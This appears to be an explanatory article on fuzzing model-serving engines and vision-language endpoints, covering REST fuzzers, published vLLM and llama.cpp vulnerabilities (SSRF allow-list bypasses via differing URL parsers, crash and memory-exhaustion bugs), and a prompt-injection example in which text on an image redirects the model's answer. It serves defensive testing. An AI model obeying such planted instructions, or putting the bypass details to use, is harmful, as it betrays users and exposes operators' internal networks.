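# Automated fuzzing of model-serving APIs and vision-language model endpoints

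## How a model endpoint handles a request and how a fuzzer tests it

Fuzzing is a form of automated software testing in which a program called a fuzzer generates large numbers of inputs, feeds them to the software under test and monitors it for failures. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) credits the word "fuzz" to Miller and colleagues, who coined it in 1990 for a program that sent a stream of random characters to another program. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Cisco use fuzzing to find security flaws before attackers, who use the same technique, find them.

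A newer target for fuzzing is the software that serves language models over the web. A language model takes text and continues it. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images, and often video, together with text and answers in text. A serving engine, such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp, receives web requests, schedules them and runs the model. Clients reach the engine through endpoints, which are web addresses that each accept one kind of request, such as a chat completion. The engine has the same kinds of bugs as other software. The model can also produce bad output while the engine works correctly, and tests that catch engine bugs will usually miss those failures.

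### The path of one request

Suppose a client sends a chat endpoint a photograph of a bakery's price list and asks what a rye loaf costs. vLLM is a convenient example of an engine that could handle this request because its developers publish its source code and design notes. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes three kinds of process: an API server that handles web traffic and prepares the input, an engine core that schedules requests, and a worker for each graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. A typical machine with four GPUs therefore runs six processes.

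The request arrives over HTTP with a body in JSON, a text format made of named fields. If the operator has set an API key, the server checks for it first. In vLLM's published server code, this check covers only paths that begin with /v1. *vLLM V1*, a third-party guide to the source, lists endpoints outside that prefix that convert text to tokens and back. With this code, those endpoints would accept requests without a key, and a tester who looks only at the chat endpoint would miss them.

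Next the server checks the JSON fields against a declared request type. For example, the messages must form a list and the temperature must be a number. Some rules involve more than one field, such as the rule that a request can include streaming options only if it also asks for a stream. If a request breaks a rule, the server returns HTTP status 400, "bad request". All later stages rely on these checks, but some fields are checked less strictly than others. Two fields let a client pass settings to the image loader and the image preprocessor, and the declared type allows any kind of value for those settings. The code that uses the values later has to check them.

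A chat template, written in the templating language Jinja, then joins the messages into one string and adds the special markers the model needs, such as those that separate speakers' turns. It leaves a placeholder where the picture belongs. The tokenizer converts the string into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text. For chat requests, it adds no special tokens by default because the template has already supplied them. This works if the template put every marker in the right place and nothing in the user's text looks like a marker. A client can also submit its own template, but only if the operator has enabled that option.

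The request may contain the photograph as base64, which encodes binary data as text, or it may give an address from which the server fetches the image. The loader in vLLM's source accepts inline data, web addresses and local files. A local file must be under a directory that the operator has allowed. If the operator has listed allowed domains, a web address must belong to one of them; otherwise, the loader accepts any host. By contrast, NVIDIA's Dynamo, a serving framework that can run vLLM behind its own front end, by default refuses plain HTTP and hostnames that resolve to private addresses. These defaults matter because the server fetches the image from inside the operator's network, so an attacker who chooses the address may reach machines that he could not reach directly. This attack is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

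vLLM's loader reads an image file's width and height and checks the number of pixels against a limit before it decodes the pixels and converts the colours. This order protects against a small file that unpacks into an enormous picture. The loader catches the errors that unreadable or unrecognised files normally cause and turns them into a "failed to load image" message. The decoding library could raise other kinds of error that the loader does not catch, and error handlers further up determine what the client sees in those cases.

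Preprocessing converts the decoded picture into numbers for the model. It also replaces the single placeholder with a run of placeholder tokens, one for each vector that the image will occupy in the model's input. The standard processors, from the Hugging Face library, raise an error if the number of placeholders in the text differs from the number of images. But vLLM caches processed images, and on a partial cache hit it gives the processor only the images that aren't in the cache, so the numbers no longer match. vLLM's *Multi-Modal Data Processing* explains that the developers avoided this problem by giving the processor dummy text with the right number of placeholders and inserting the real ones afterwards. The library's check therefore runs on the dummy text, and vLLM's own code must keep the real prompt consistent.

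The API server then passes the request to the engine core. The engine core's scheduler decides which requests advance at each step and manages the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so the engine doesn't have to recompute earlier text. The placeholder tokens reserve space in this cache for the image, according to *Input Processing Pipeline*, in the documentation for the vLLM offshoot nm-vllm. If an earlier step miscounted these tokens, the engine would reserve the wrong amount of space. By default a single engine core serves all clients, so an error that stops it stops the service for everyone.

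On the GPU, an image encoder turns the picture into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and the engine merges them with the text embeddings. LLaVA, for example, is a VLM that uses an encoder called CLIP (Red Hat, 2025). The number of image embeddings must exactly match the number of positions reserved for them. After the merge, the price list and the question form one sequence, which the language model extends token by token.

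The server converts the new tokens back into text. It may also run that text through parsers that pick out reasoning or calls to external tools, so the model's output is another input that the software must parse correctly. If the client asked for a stream, the server sends the reply in pieces and sends status 200 ("success") early, so a later engine failure can't change the status. If the client disconnects halfway, the engine has to abandon the work and free the memory. The documentation for vllm-mlx, a separate engine for Apple hardware, describes much the same order of stages, ending with the release of request and model state after an error, a timeout or a disconnection.

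### The fuzzing loop

Manès and colleagues define fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that "protrudes" from the space of inputs the program expects. A fuzzer can go outside the expected space by violating any of the conditions above, for example by sending a field of the wrong type, an image with a false header, or an extra placeholder.

The usual procedure is a loop. Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli (2025), in *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing*, describe it for AFL++, one of the most widely used fuzzers:

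1. The fuzzer picks a seed, a starting input that a person has usually written. Small seeds and seeds it has used less often have a better chance.
2. It mutates the seed. AFL++ has 32 mutation operations, from flipping one bit to deleting a block of bytes, and in its main stage it applies between 2 and 16 of them in a row.
3. It executes the program on the result.
4. An oracle, the rule that decides whether a run shows a failure, delivers its verdict. The basic oracle asks whether the program crashed.
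5. The fuzzer saves a crashing input for a person to inspect. If the input did not crash the program but reached code that no earlier input had reached, it joins the seeds. Then the loop starts again, often millions of times.

The choice of mutations affects how much code a fuzzer covers. AFL++ draws each operation with a fixed probability, regardless of what came before. Kitsios and colleagues built a variant that learns which operations work well after a given one, and it covered the most code in 10 of 13 test programs.

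For a chat endpoint, the seeds would be valid requests with small valid pictures. Mutating their raw bytes is mostly a waste of effort, because deleting a block of bytes from a JSON body usually makes it invalid, and the server returns a 400 before the tokenizer runs. Manès and colleagues describe the same problem with file formats that carry checksums, where the program rejects most altered files before parsing them. A fuzzer gets further if it alters individual fields, or only the picture, and then builds a well-formed request around the change. It can also build requests from scratch, for example from an OpenAPI description, a machine-readable file that lists an API's endpoints and parameters. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) calls these two approaches mutation-based and generation-based fuzzing.

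A fuzzer can find only the bugs its oracle can detect. Operating systems report fatal errors such as an illegal memory access, so crashes are easy to detect, but some memory errors cause no crash. If an overflow replaces one valid address with another, the program may run to the end and return a wrong result. Testers therefore compile programs with sanitizers, which add checks that stop the program as soon as it does something unsafe. Manès and colleagues give an average slowdown of 73% for AddressSanitizer, which catches many illegal memory accesses, and about 150% for MemorySanitizer, which looks for use of uninitialised memory.

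The oracle for a web server has to check for more than crashes, because a good server catches most errors and keeps running. Status 400 is the correct response to a malformed request, but status 500, "internal server error", means that the server failed in a way nobody had planned for. A request that never finishes is also suspicious, as is memory that stays occupied after the client disconnects. A streamed reply can begin with status 200 and fail later, so the oracle has to read the whole stream and then check that the engine still answers an ordinary request.

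A long run may save thousands of failing inputs that trigger the same few bugs. Fuzzers commonly group these inputs by the chain of function calls active when the program crashed. Manès and colleagues question how reliable this is, because corrupted memory often causes a crash far from the faulty code. Fuzzers can also minimize each saved input, cutting it down to the part that still triggers the failure.

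### Blackbox, greybox and whitebox fuzzing

Fuzzers differ in how much information they use about the program. A blackbox fuzzer uses only inputs and outputs. A whitebox fuzzer analyses the program's internals, typically by symbolic execution: it collects the conditions along a path through the code, writes them as a formula and has a solver compute an input that satisfies it. A greybox fuzzer uses partial information from inside the running program, usually a record of which code ran. *Hyperfuzzing* (2023) gives zzuf as an example of a blackbox fuzzer, SAGE of a whitebox one and AFL, the predecessor of AFL++, of a greybox one. The boundaries between these categories are somewhat imprecise. *Fuzzing Frameworks for Server-side Web Applications* (2024) classes every fuzzer without access to source code as blackbox, while Manès and colleagues classify fuzzers by what they observe during a run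 and acknowledge that some cases require judgement.

Blackbox fuzzers trade depth for speed. If a piece of code runs only when a four-byte field holds one particular value, random bytes will hit that value about once in 4.3 billion attempts, whereas a solver can compute it directly. Blackbox fuzzers compensate by running many more tests, but that advantage probably shrinks on a model endpoint, where every test that reaches the GPU requires a run of the model.

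The choice of fuzzing method often depends on access. A customer of a commercial API sees only requests and replies, and so can only do blackbox testing. Someone who runs an open-source engine can record code coverage or KV cache events and use them to guide the fuzzer, though the tools suit some engines better than others. For example, AFL's own compiler wrapper handles only C and C++, so it suits llama.cpp better than the Python code of vLLM's API server.

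Testers run all of this on systems they own or are authorized to test. A request that stops a shared scheduler cuts off every other customer, and a test of media fetching can send traffic to a stranger's machine.

### Software failures and model failures

In one test from the bakery example, the fuzzer cuts the picture file short. If the loader handles the error, the server reports to the client that the image is unreadable and passes the test. If the error goes unhandled, a process crashes or the server returns status 500, and a crash detector records a failure. A programmer can then find and fix the faulty code.

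In another test the file is intact, but somebody has added an instruction at the foot of the price list to answer every question with the name of a fruit. The user asks for the price of a rye loaf and the model answers "pear". The JSON is valid, the picture decodes, the placeholders match and the reply goes out with status 200, so a crash detector records a pass. Code coverage also helps little, because the engine runs essentially the same code whether the model names a price or a fruit.

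To catch this failure, the oracle has to check the answer against the user's question. If the user had asked for an example of a reply that follows the instruction in the last line, "pear" would have been acceptable. Testers usually avoid this problem by choosing a goal in advance, an answer the model would be very unlikely to give otherwise, and checking each reply for it. Because models normally choose their words with some randomness, a single trial is weak evidence. The common measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker achieves the stated goal.

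The fruit line is a prompt injection, which is text or media that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction instead of its user's or operator's. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in their own request, for instance to override the operator's rules. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts it in material that the model reads for someone else, such as a web page, a document or a picture. The distinction depends on who gives the instruction to whom, not on the medium. The fruit line is therefore indirect if a stranger wrote it on the price list, but direct if the user drew it onto the photograph to get past the operator's rules.

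SC Media reports that in 2023 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, closely linked prompt injection to jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into breaking its safety rules. By 2025, OWASP's description separated direct from indirect injection more clearly and covered models that take images.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, explains why a model obeys an instruction written on a price list. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, whatever the data contains. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text before it,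 including both the operator's rules and a stranger's note. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and advises developers to limit what a successful attack can do.

The harm depends mostly on the system around the model. A wrong answer about bread harms nobody, but OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* lists more serious possible results, including disclosure of sensitive information, unauthorized use of functions available to the model, and execution of arbitrary commands in connected systems. The endpoint could return status 200 in each of those cases too.

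## Generating requests from an API description

To build well-formed requests, a fuzzer needs the fields that each endpoint accepts, their types and their permitted ranges. An OpenAPI description lists the fields and types, and often the ranges. The format, which began as Swagger in 2011, has been used mostly to test REST APIs. In this common style of web API, clients create, read, change and delete things such as files or user accounts by sending HTTP requests to their addresses. Fuzzers for REST APIs predate vLLM but can test any server that has an OpenAPI description.

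### Choosing values

Take max_tokens, the field with which a client limits the length of a chat reply, and suppose that a description declares it as an integer from 1 to 4,096. Any number in that range makes a valid request. Bugs are more likely at the ends of the range, just outside it, and at the points where a number no longer fits into one of the computer's standard integer formats. A fuzzer might try these values:

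| Value | Kind | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | valid | an ordinary request, for comparison |
| 1 | boundary | the smallest permitted value |
| 4,096 | boundary | the largest permitted value |
| 0 | invalid | one below the range; some programs read zero as "no limit" |
| −1 | invalid | a negative number where the code expects a count |
| 4,097 | invalid | one above the range |
| 2,147,483,648 | invalid | one more than a signed 32-bit integer can hold |
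| 9,223,372,036,854,775,808 | invalid | one more than a signed 64-bit integer can hold |
| 1.5 | invalid | a fraction |
| "16" | invalid | text that looks like a number |

The server should accept the first three and reject the others with status 400, although a lenient parser might convert the text "16" to a number and accept it. The server would also be right to reject 4,096 if the model's context window, the number of tokens it can handle at once, is also 4,096, because a reply of that length would leave no room for the prompt. OpenAPI cannot express a limit that depends on the length of the prompt, so the fuzzer cannot determine the correct response from the description alone.

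Fields also interact. If a tester picks eight acceptable values each for max_tokens, temperature (which controls how random the model's choice of words is) and top_p (which restricts that choice to the most likely tokens), there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations. If the tester only needs every pair of values from different fields to occur together in some request, 64 requests are enough. The tester can construct them by numbering each field's values from 0 to 7, listing all 64 combinations of the first two fields, and setting the third field in each to the remainder after dividing the sum of the first two by 8. Values of any two fields then determine the value of the third, so each pair occurs exactly once. Fewer requests would not be enough, because the first two fields alone have 64 pairs.

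The saving grows quickly. Nine fields with eight values each have about 134 million combinations, but a similar construction, using finite-field arithmetic, still covers every pair of values in 64 requests. This is useful for testing a model endpoint, where every accepted request uses GPU time. However, some bugs need a particular combination of three values, and these 64 requests include only one in eight of those combinations.

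Invalid values are best tested one at a time. If a request contains two of them, the server may reject it because of the first and never run the code that mishandles the second.

### Chaining calls with RESTler

Some requests only work after others. For instance, a client may have to upload a file and give the file's identifier in a later request. A fuzzer that makes up identifiers will mostly test the error message for unknown files.

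Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk (2018), in *REST-ler*, introduced a fuzzer, now usually spelled RESTler, that works out such dependencies from the API description. It works as follows:

1. It converts each kind of request into a template. Some parts of the template are fixed, and the others take values from a small dictionary for each type. In the paper's experiments the integers were 0 and 1, and the strings were "sampleString" and the empty string.
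2. It compares what replies contain with what requests need. If creating a blog post returns an identifier, and deleting a post requires one, then the request to create has to come before the request to delete.
3. It tries single requests, then sequences of two, then three. At each step it appends only requests whose required identifiers appear in earlier replies.
4. It keeps a sequence for further extension only if the last request succeeded. If the server refused the request, RESTler drops that sequence.

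Atlidakis and his co-authors tested RESTler's two main ideas, dependencies and feedback from replies, on a small blog service with a planted bug. The bug appeared only when a client updated a post using a checksum the server had returned earlier. When RESTler ignored dependencies, it covered 130 lines of code and never found the bug. When it used dependencies but ignored feedback, it found the bug and covered about 150 lines, but ran more than 4,600 tests in 1,750 seconds. With both, it reached the same coverage in 179 seconds with fewer than 800 tests.

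They then ran RESTler on GitLab, a large service for hosting source code. In the part of the API that deals with commits, which are saved changes to code, single requests covered 498 lines beyond those that run at start-up, sequences of two covered 959, and sequences of three covered 1,453. The increase makes sense, since a user has to create a project and post a commit before selecting that commit. A brute-force search would have had to try more than 21 million sequences of up to four requests, while RESTler kept 2,153.

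Several of the bugs came from the simplest dictionary values. When a client posted a commit with an empty branch name, GitLab's Ruby code passed the name to a C library, which raised an error that the Ruby code did not handle, and the server returned status 500. A very large integer in another field also caused an unhandled error. A string containing a null byte (a character with the value zero) triggered so many failures through one shared parsing library that the researchers removed it from the dictionary to make other bugs visible.

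The experiments support the case for chaining, but they do not compare RESTler with any other fuzzer, and Atlidakis and colleagues were unsure how serious the GitLab bugs were. Chaining is more useful for endpoints that store something on the server, such as files, than for plain chat completions, where the client normally sends the whole conversation each time.

### Schemathesis and minimal failing requests

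RESTler depends on a user's dictionary for its values. *Deriving Semantics-Aware Fuzzers from Web API Schemas* (Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo, 2021) describes Schemathesis, a fuzzer that derives values from the schema, the part of an API description that defines which data is permitted. Schemathesis uses property-based testing, in which a tester states a rule that should hold for every input, such as that no request should cause a server error, and a library searches for an input that breaks it. Schemathesis uses Hypothesis, a popular Python library, for this search.

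A schema for an integer between 0 and 10 translates directly into a generator. But real schemas often combine several conditions, and a naive generator would produce a value that meets one condition and discard it if it failed another. Schemathesis avoids much of this waste by simplifying the schema first. For example, if one condition forbids an object from having any fields and another restricts any field called "a" to text, only an empty object satisfies both, and the generator can produce it immediately.

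To make invalid requests, Schemathesis changes the schema and generates data from the changed version. A schema that permits integers from 0 to 10 might become one that permits only integers outside that range. The resulting request is wrong in one specific way but otherwise resembles a real one, so it is more likely to reach code that randomly corrupted requests would miss.

When a request fails, Hypothesis tries to shrink it. Suppose a chat request with six messages and ten optional settings produces status 500. Hypothesis removes messages and settings, shortens strings and lowers numbers, resending the request after each change. It keeps a change only if the failure remains. The developer might end up with one message and one setting, which is much easier to debug. Shrinking also reduces duplicate reports. In Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo's evaluation, Schemathesis usually reported each defect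 once, while another tool, APIFuzzer, reported the defects it found in one service an average of 1,276 times each.

That evaluation ran Schemathesis in three configurations and seven other fuzzers in their default settings on 16 open-source services, 30 times each. Schemathesis found between 1.4 and 4.5 times as many defects as the next-best fuzzer on each service. It reported 755 in its most thorough configuration, but only 111 of these were server errors. Another 436 were unexpected status codes, and developers could remove some of those by correcting the description. On server errors alone, its lead ranged from 15 against 13 on one service to 80 against 17 on another. Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo were testing their own tool, which is an obvious weakness in the comparison. Schemathesis was also the only fuzzer that ran on more than two-thirds of the services without a fatal internal error,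 so part of its lead came from running where others failed.

In 2021 Schemathesis could chain requests only if the description contained "links", optional entries that show which value in a reply belongs in which later request. Developers often leave them out. According to its current documentation, Schemathesis now reuses values from the server's replies in later requests. It also gives a minimal command to reproduce each finding.

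### Recent comparisons

Sahin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web Fuzzing Commons, Dataset, Guidelines and Evaluations*, carried out the broadest recent comparisons of REST fuzzers. In 2025 they ran six fuzzers on 36 APIs for an hour each and repeated every run ten times. One of the six, LlamaRestTest, uses small language models to help generate tests. The averages were:

| Fuzzer | Endpoints with at least one successful reply | Endpoints per API that returned status 500 | Lines of code covered |
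|---|---|---|---|
| EvoMaster | 47.4% | 6.5 | 42.3% |
| RESTler | 23.6% | 1.0 | 27.6% |
| Schemathesis | 17.8% | 2.7 | 25.9% |
| ARAT-RL | 13.8% | 1.8 | 22.3% |
| LlamaRestTest | 12.9% | 1.8 | 22.1% |
| EmRest | 5.6% | 0.8 | 18.4% |

Starting an API without sending any requests covered 15.1% of its code on average, so the weaker tools added very little. LlamaRestTest got no successful reply from 27 of the 36 APIs. This is poor evidence against language models in general, because most runs of the weaker fuzzers either crashed or made no usable calls. Common causes included small errors in an API description and a missing prefix in the endpoints' addresses. On one API where LlamaRestTest worked, it covered 85.5% of the code, more than any other fuzzer.

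EvoMaster's lead should also be discounted somewhat, because its developers ran the experiment and had already fixed any crashes it had on these APIs. None of the fuzzers had login details, although 15 of the APIs require them. When the team later gave EvoMaster these details, its average coverage on those 15 APIs rose from 26.2% to 35.5%.

In late 2026 the team ran a second comparison, with login details, on 56 APIs. This time CATS came first, followed by Schemathesis, EvoMaster and WuppieFuzz. The developers of all four took part and fixed problems found in trial runs, including how CATS and Schemathesis handled address prefixes. The new order therefore reflects those fixes as well as the quality of each fuzzer's tests. None of the four was designed around language models, so the 2025 result is still the better, though weak, guide to that approach.

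It is unclear whether either ranking would hold for a serving engine, because all the APIs in the collection run on the Java platform and answer quickly. One fuzzer made 572,000 calls in an hour, whereas a tester who waits one second for each chat reply can make 3,600. Testers can recover some speed by loading a very small model, since testing the engine's error handling does not require good answers.

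These comparisons no longer include RESTler. Sahin and colleagues report that its developers have stopped maintaining it and last released a version in January 2025.

### Schema tests in vLLM

*Add property-based testing for vLLM endpoints* (pull request 16721), by Tarun Kumar with co-author Nick Hill, added Schemathesis to vLLM's test suite. The tests generate requests from the server's OpenAPI 3.1 schema, which determines the starting set of endpoints in place of a hand-written list of cases. The commit message does not list individual endpoints or exclusions. It also does not credit the tests with finding any bugs, so the commit shows that vLLM's developers adopted the method, but not how many bugs it finds in a serving engine.

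Published flaws give a better idea of what such tests can reach. The three below all involve the kinds of input a fuzzer generates, though their advisories do not specify whether fuzzing was used to find them.

#### A schema inside the request

To let a model use an external tool, a client sends a definition of the tool along with the messages. The definition includes a schema for the tool's arguments. A bakery's ordering tool, for instance, might need a text field for the product and a number for the quantity. The serving engine can compile this schema and use it to make the model's output match the schema.

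CVE-2025-48944 is a flaw in how vLLM handled these schemas. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2023* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, vLLM did not validate two fields, one that names a data type and one that contains a regular expression, which is a pattern describing permitted text. A single request with an unknown type or a malformed expression caused an error in C++ code and crashed the worker. Everyone else using the engine then received status 500 until somebody restarted the worker. The flaw affected versions from 0.8.0 until the fix in 0.9.0. The person who reported it also tried to run a command on the server through the expression field, but failed.

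The GitLab bug with the empty branch name had much the same cause. In both cases, code in a high-level language passed unchecked text to a native library and did not handle the library's error.

Ordinary request validation could easily miss this flaw because the request contains one schema inside another. The server's developers write the outer schema, which describes the chat request, and the client writes the inner schema, which describes the tool. If the outer schema requires only that the tool's parameters be an object, an inner schema with a misspelled type name still satisfies it. The request correctly passes the outer check, and the error appears only when the engine compiles the inner schema.

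A fuzzer that follows the outer schema has a similar problem. It can put any object in that position, but a random object is unlikely to have the right field names in the right places, so the compiler may have nothing to process. The tester can solve this by giving the fuzzer a separate generator for almost-correct schemas. Schemathesis lets users replace its generators this way, and the JSON Schema standard provides a schema for schemas that a generator could start from.

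Stricter validation would not catch every bad expression, because regular expressions come in several dialects. In a public directory of almost 67,000 API endpoints, Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo found 170 that Schemathesis could not handle because they used expressions incompatible with Python. Most of the developers presumably did not intend to cause errors. An engine therefore needs to catch the compiler's error and return status 400, even after checking the schema.

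This flaw also interferes with shrinking. After the crash, every request fails until the worker restarts. If Hypothesis keeps removing parts of the original request while the worker is down, each smaller version will appear to reproduce the bug, and the "minimal" request may contain nothing wrong. The test setup has to restart the worker after each crash and confirm that an ordinary request succeeds before shrinking continues.

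#### A negative number with a delayed effect

When a conversation fills the context window, llama.cpp's server can discard a block of older tokens and move the later ones back to close the gap. A client can set the size of that block. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) explains that the server took this number from the JSON without checking whether it was negative. A negative size reverses the start and end of the block and moves tokens in the wrong direction, so the server writes outside the memory it should be using. The write can crash the process and might allow an attacker to run code. No fix was available when the advisory appeared in January 2026.

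A fuzzer would try a negative number early, but it could still miss the bug, because nothing goes wrong until the context fills. Testers usually keep prompts and replies short to save time, so the server would accept the negative value and return a normal reply with status 200, and the test would pass.

Covering every pair of request values might not help either, because whether the context fills depends on the lengths of the prompt and the reply and on the context's size, which the operator sets when starting the server. A tester can fill the context much more easily by giving the test server a very small one. Compiling llama.cpp with AddressSanitizer would also help.

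The fuzzer can find the mistake more easily if the API description gives zero as the minimum. It can then send a negative value and expect status 400. A reply with status 200 reveals the missing check on the first request, before any memory is at risk. But a developer who forgot the check in the code may well have left the minimum out of the description too.

#### A header too large to store

An HTTP request begins with headers, short lines that carry information such as the data format or the client's API key. OSV's *CVE-2025-48956* (2025) describes how a single request with an extremely large header could exhaust a vLLM server's memory, possibly causing it to crash or stop responding. The flaw affected versions from 0.1.0 until the fix in 0.10.1.1.

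The attacker did not need to log in. The API key normally arrives in a header, so the server must read at least some headers before it can check the key. It validates the JSON body later still, and the request in the advisory is a GET request, which normally has no body.

A fuzzer that works only from an API description would probably miss this flaw. The description lists headers the API uses, but a client can add others, and generators usually keep strings short so that tests run quickly. To find the flaw, testers need a separate test that increases the size of each part of the HTTP request, including parts the description omits. The test should run in a container with a memory limit so that a successful attack does not also crash the tester's machine.

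### What the checks can detect

Status 500 is a popular oracle because it requires no knowledge of what the API is for, but it is crude. Sahin and his co-authors note that many of these errors come from incomplete input validation and have limited severity. Atlidakis and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle also misses some bugs, since a server can expose private information without returning an error. In the header attack, the server may run out of memory before it can send a status code, so a broken connection must also count as a possible failure.

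Schemathesis adds checks based on the API description. It can flag a reply that has an undeclared status code, the wrong content type or a body that does not match the schema, and it can flag a server that accepts an invalid request. These checks find mistakes that cause no crash, but they depend on the description being correct and complete. Some web frameworks generate the description from the server's own code. If the code omits a limit, the generated description omits it too, and the checks will not detect the omission.

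Other checks detect the lasting effects of a test. CATS, for example, checks whether requests that used to work start to fail after the fuzzer has written data to the server. Sending a serving engine an ordinary chat request after every test would expose the tool-schema crash at once, but it would miss the header problem if the server kept running with most of its memory in use. Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo also describe checks for slow replies, but these are usually off by default because someone has to choose a time limit. That choice is harder for a model server, where a long reply can legitimately take a long time.

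A catalogue by Sahin and colleagues lists 52 kinds of fault that REST fuzzers can detect automatically, and the fuzzers in the 2026 comparison reported up to 29 of them. The figure of 29 is based on the tools' own reports, and some of those may be false alarms.

Saved tests can also mislead. When the team reran tests generated by EvoMaster, 20% failed because a reply no longer matched the recorded one. Some replies contained timestamps, and others depended on the order of the tests. Chat replies vary even more, so a saved test for a chat endpoint should check the reply's status and structure, not its wording.

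For some endpoints, a tester can write a stricter rule. For example, a fuzzer can use vLLM's two tokenizer endpoints to convert a string to tokens and back, then compare the result with the original. Some tokenizers alter spaces or unusual characters, so the tester may need to allow for a few differences. The rule can still catch a wrong answer that arrives with status 200 and matches the schema.

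## Malformed images, video, embeddings and media addresses

An OpenAPI description gives a fuzzer very little information about pictures. In a chat request, an image is a string, and nearly any string satisfies the schema. The structure that matters is inside the file, so the tester has to add a generator for media. Each stage of the media path gives that generator something different to vary:

| Stage | What the fuzzer varies | Possible failure |
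|---|---|---|
| Fetching the file | scheme, host and port of the address; redirects; size and speed of the download | the server contacts a machine it should not reach, or runs out of memory |
| Decoding | container, codec, lengths in the headers, missing data | native code crashes or writes outside its memory |
| Preprocessing | width, height, number and order of colour channels | the software cuts the picture into the wrong number of pieces |
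| Reading embeddings that the client sends | number of dimensions and the size of each | the numbers do not fit into the model's input |
| Merging with the text | number of placeholder tokens and number of attached files | the engine looks up a picture that does not exist |

A container is a file format, such as MP4, that packages video and sound, and a codec is a method of compressing them. The two vary independently, so a common container can hold data in an unusual codec. As with JSON fields, a fuzzer should keep the rest of the input valid when it changes one part. If it changes the width in a PNG file, for example, it also has to recompute a checksum.

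### Addresses inside the operator's network

From version 0.5.0, vLLM's loader fetched media from client-supplied addresses without adequately restricting the host. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) describes the resulting SSRF flaw, CVE-2025-6242. A client could submit an address on the operator's internal network, or on the vLLM machine itself, and the server would send a GET request to it. The loader already confined local files to one directory, but this restriction didn't cover network addresses.

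The internal machine's reply is probably not a picture, so the loader will reject it and the attacker may never see it. But the error message and response time can still reveal whether anything answered, so an attacker can map the network by trying one address and port after another. Some internal services also act on the requests they receive. OSV gives the example of llm-d, which runs vLLM across many containers. An attacker could make vLLM call an internal endpoint and report a false figure for KV cache use, which might cause llm-d to add or remove servers wrongly or even shut down. vLLM's operator guide, *Security*, also warns about cloud metadata services, which are internal addresses from which a cloud machine reads its own configuration, often including temporary passwords.

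Red Hat logged the flaw as *Bug 2373716 (CVE-2025-6242)* (2025) on 18 June 2025, with a deadline of 7 October, the day the advisory came out. The fix, in version 0.11.0, added an option to list the domains that media may come from. Upgrading alone changes little, because the loader still accepts any host if the operator lists no domains.

#### Two bypasses

An allow-list only works if the code that checks an address and the code that fetches it extract the same hostname. In vLLM, they could extract different ones. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026), the loader used one Python library to check the host and another to make the request, and the two treat backslashes differently. An attacker could write an address that passed the check as a permitted host but sent the request to an internal one, bypassing the protection vLLM had added for CVE-2025-6242. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* identifies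 the checking parser as the standard library's urlparse and the fetching parser as urllib3's, which the requests library uses. The two parsers follow different specifications for web addresses.

The developers' fix for CVE-2026-24779 was to use urllib3's parser for the check as well. That should have solved the problem for files that vLLM fetches with requests. But vLLM also has an asynchronous fetching function that uses aiohttp, which parses addresses with yarl. NVD's *CVE-2026-25960 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that an attacker could bypass the new check through this function. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* again traces the difference between the parsers to backslashes.

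Public records disagree on which version fixed CVE-2026-24779. OSV lists 0.14.1, whereas NVD lists 0.15.1. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25960* lists the second bypass as affecting versions from 0.15.1 until the fix in 0.17.0. An operator on version 0.14.1 or 0.15.0 can't tell from these records which of the two flaws applies, and should upgrade.

#### Code that skips the check

Two more vLLM flaws required no trick with the address, because some code fetched media without using the shared check. OSV's *CVE-2026-34753* (2026) describes a flaw in the batch runner, which processes a file of requests. Anyone who controlled that file could make the runner send requests to any web address. OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (August 2026) describes a flaw in the processor for one model, MiMoV2Omni, which loaded images and audio with its own code. That code did not apply the list of domains or the rule about local directories,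 so an attacker could also read any file that the vLLM process could read.

| Flaw | Fixed in | Why the server fetched a forbidden address |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-6242 | 0.11.0 | the loader did not restrict hosts |
| CVE-2026-24779 | 0.14.1 or 0.15.1 | the check and the HTTP library parsed the address differently |
| CVE-2026-25960 | 0.17.0 | the same problem in the asynchronous function |
| CVE-2026-34753 | 0.19.0 | the batch runner did not check the address |
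| CVE-2026-73560 | 0.26.0 | one model's processor used its own loader |

To find parser differences, a fuzzer can pass each generated address to every parser the server uses and compare the resulting hostnames. This test needs no network or model, so it is very fast. It would probably have found both bypasses if the tester had known that the asynchronous function used a different library. A developer can remove the problem by parsing the address once, building a new address from the parts and fetching only the new address.

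To find code that skips the check, which comparing parsers would miss, the tester can set up a listener at a private address on an isolated network, leave it off the list of allowed domains, and submit its address through every endpoint and the batch runner. Any connection to the listener is a failure. The server's reply is an unreliable guide because it may report the same image-loading failure whether the server refused the address or fetched something that isn't an image. Finding the MiMoV2Omni flaw would also require running the test with that model's processor, so each model with its own loading code needs a separate run.

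#### Redirects and download limits

A permitted host can also send the server to another address through an HTTP redirect, which clients normally follow automatically. If the loader checks only the original address, an attacker who finds a redirect on a permitted site can use it to reach an internal machine. vLLM therefore recommends a setting that turns redirects off, but images on sites that rely on redirects will no longer load. The tester can check the setting by adding a redirect from a permitted test host to the private listener.

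By default, vLLM also stops any download once it exceeds 256 MB, before the whole file is in memory. A size limit doesn't help against a host that sends one byte at a time, so the fetching functions also need a time limit.

Even a perfect allow-list can let through unsafe files. The example in vLLM's guide permits github.com and Wikimedia's upload server, which both host files uploaded by the public. An attacker could put a malformed image on either site and submit its address.

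### Files that fail to decode

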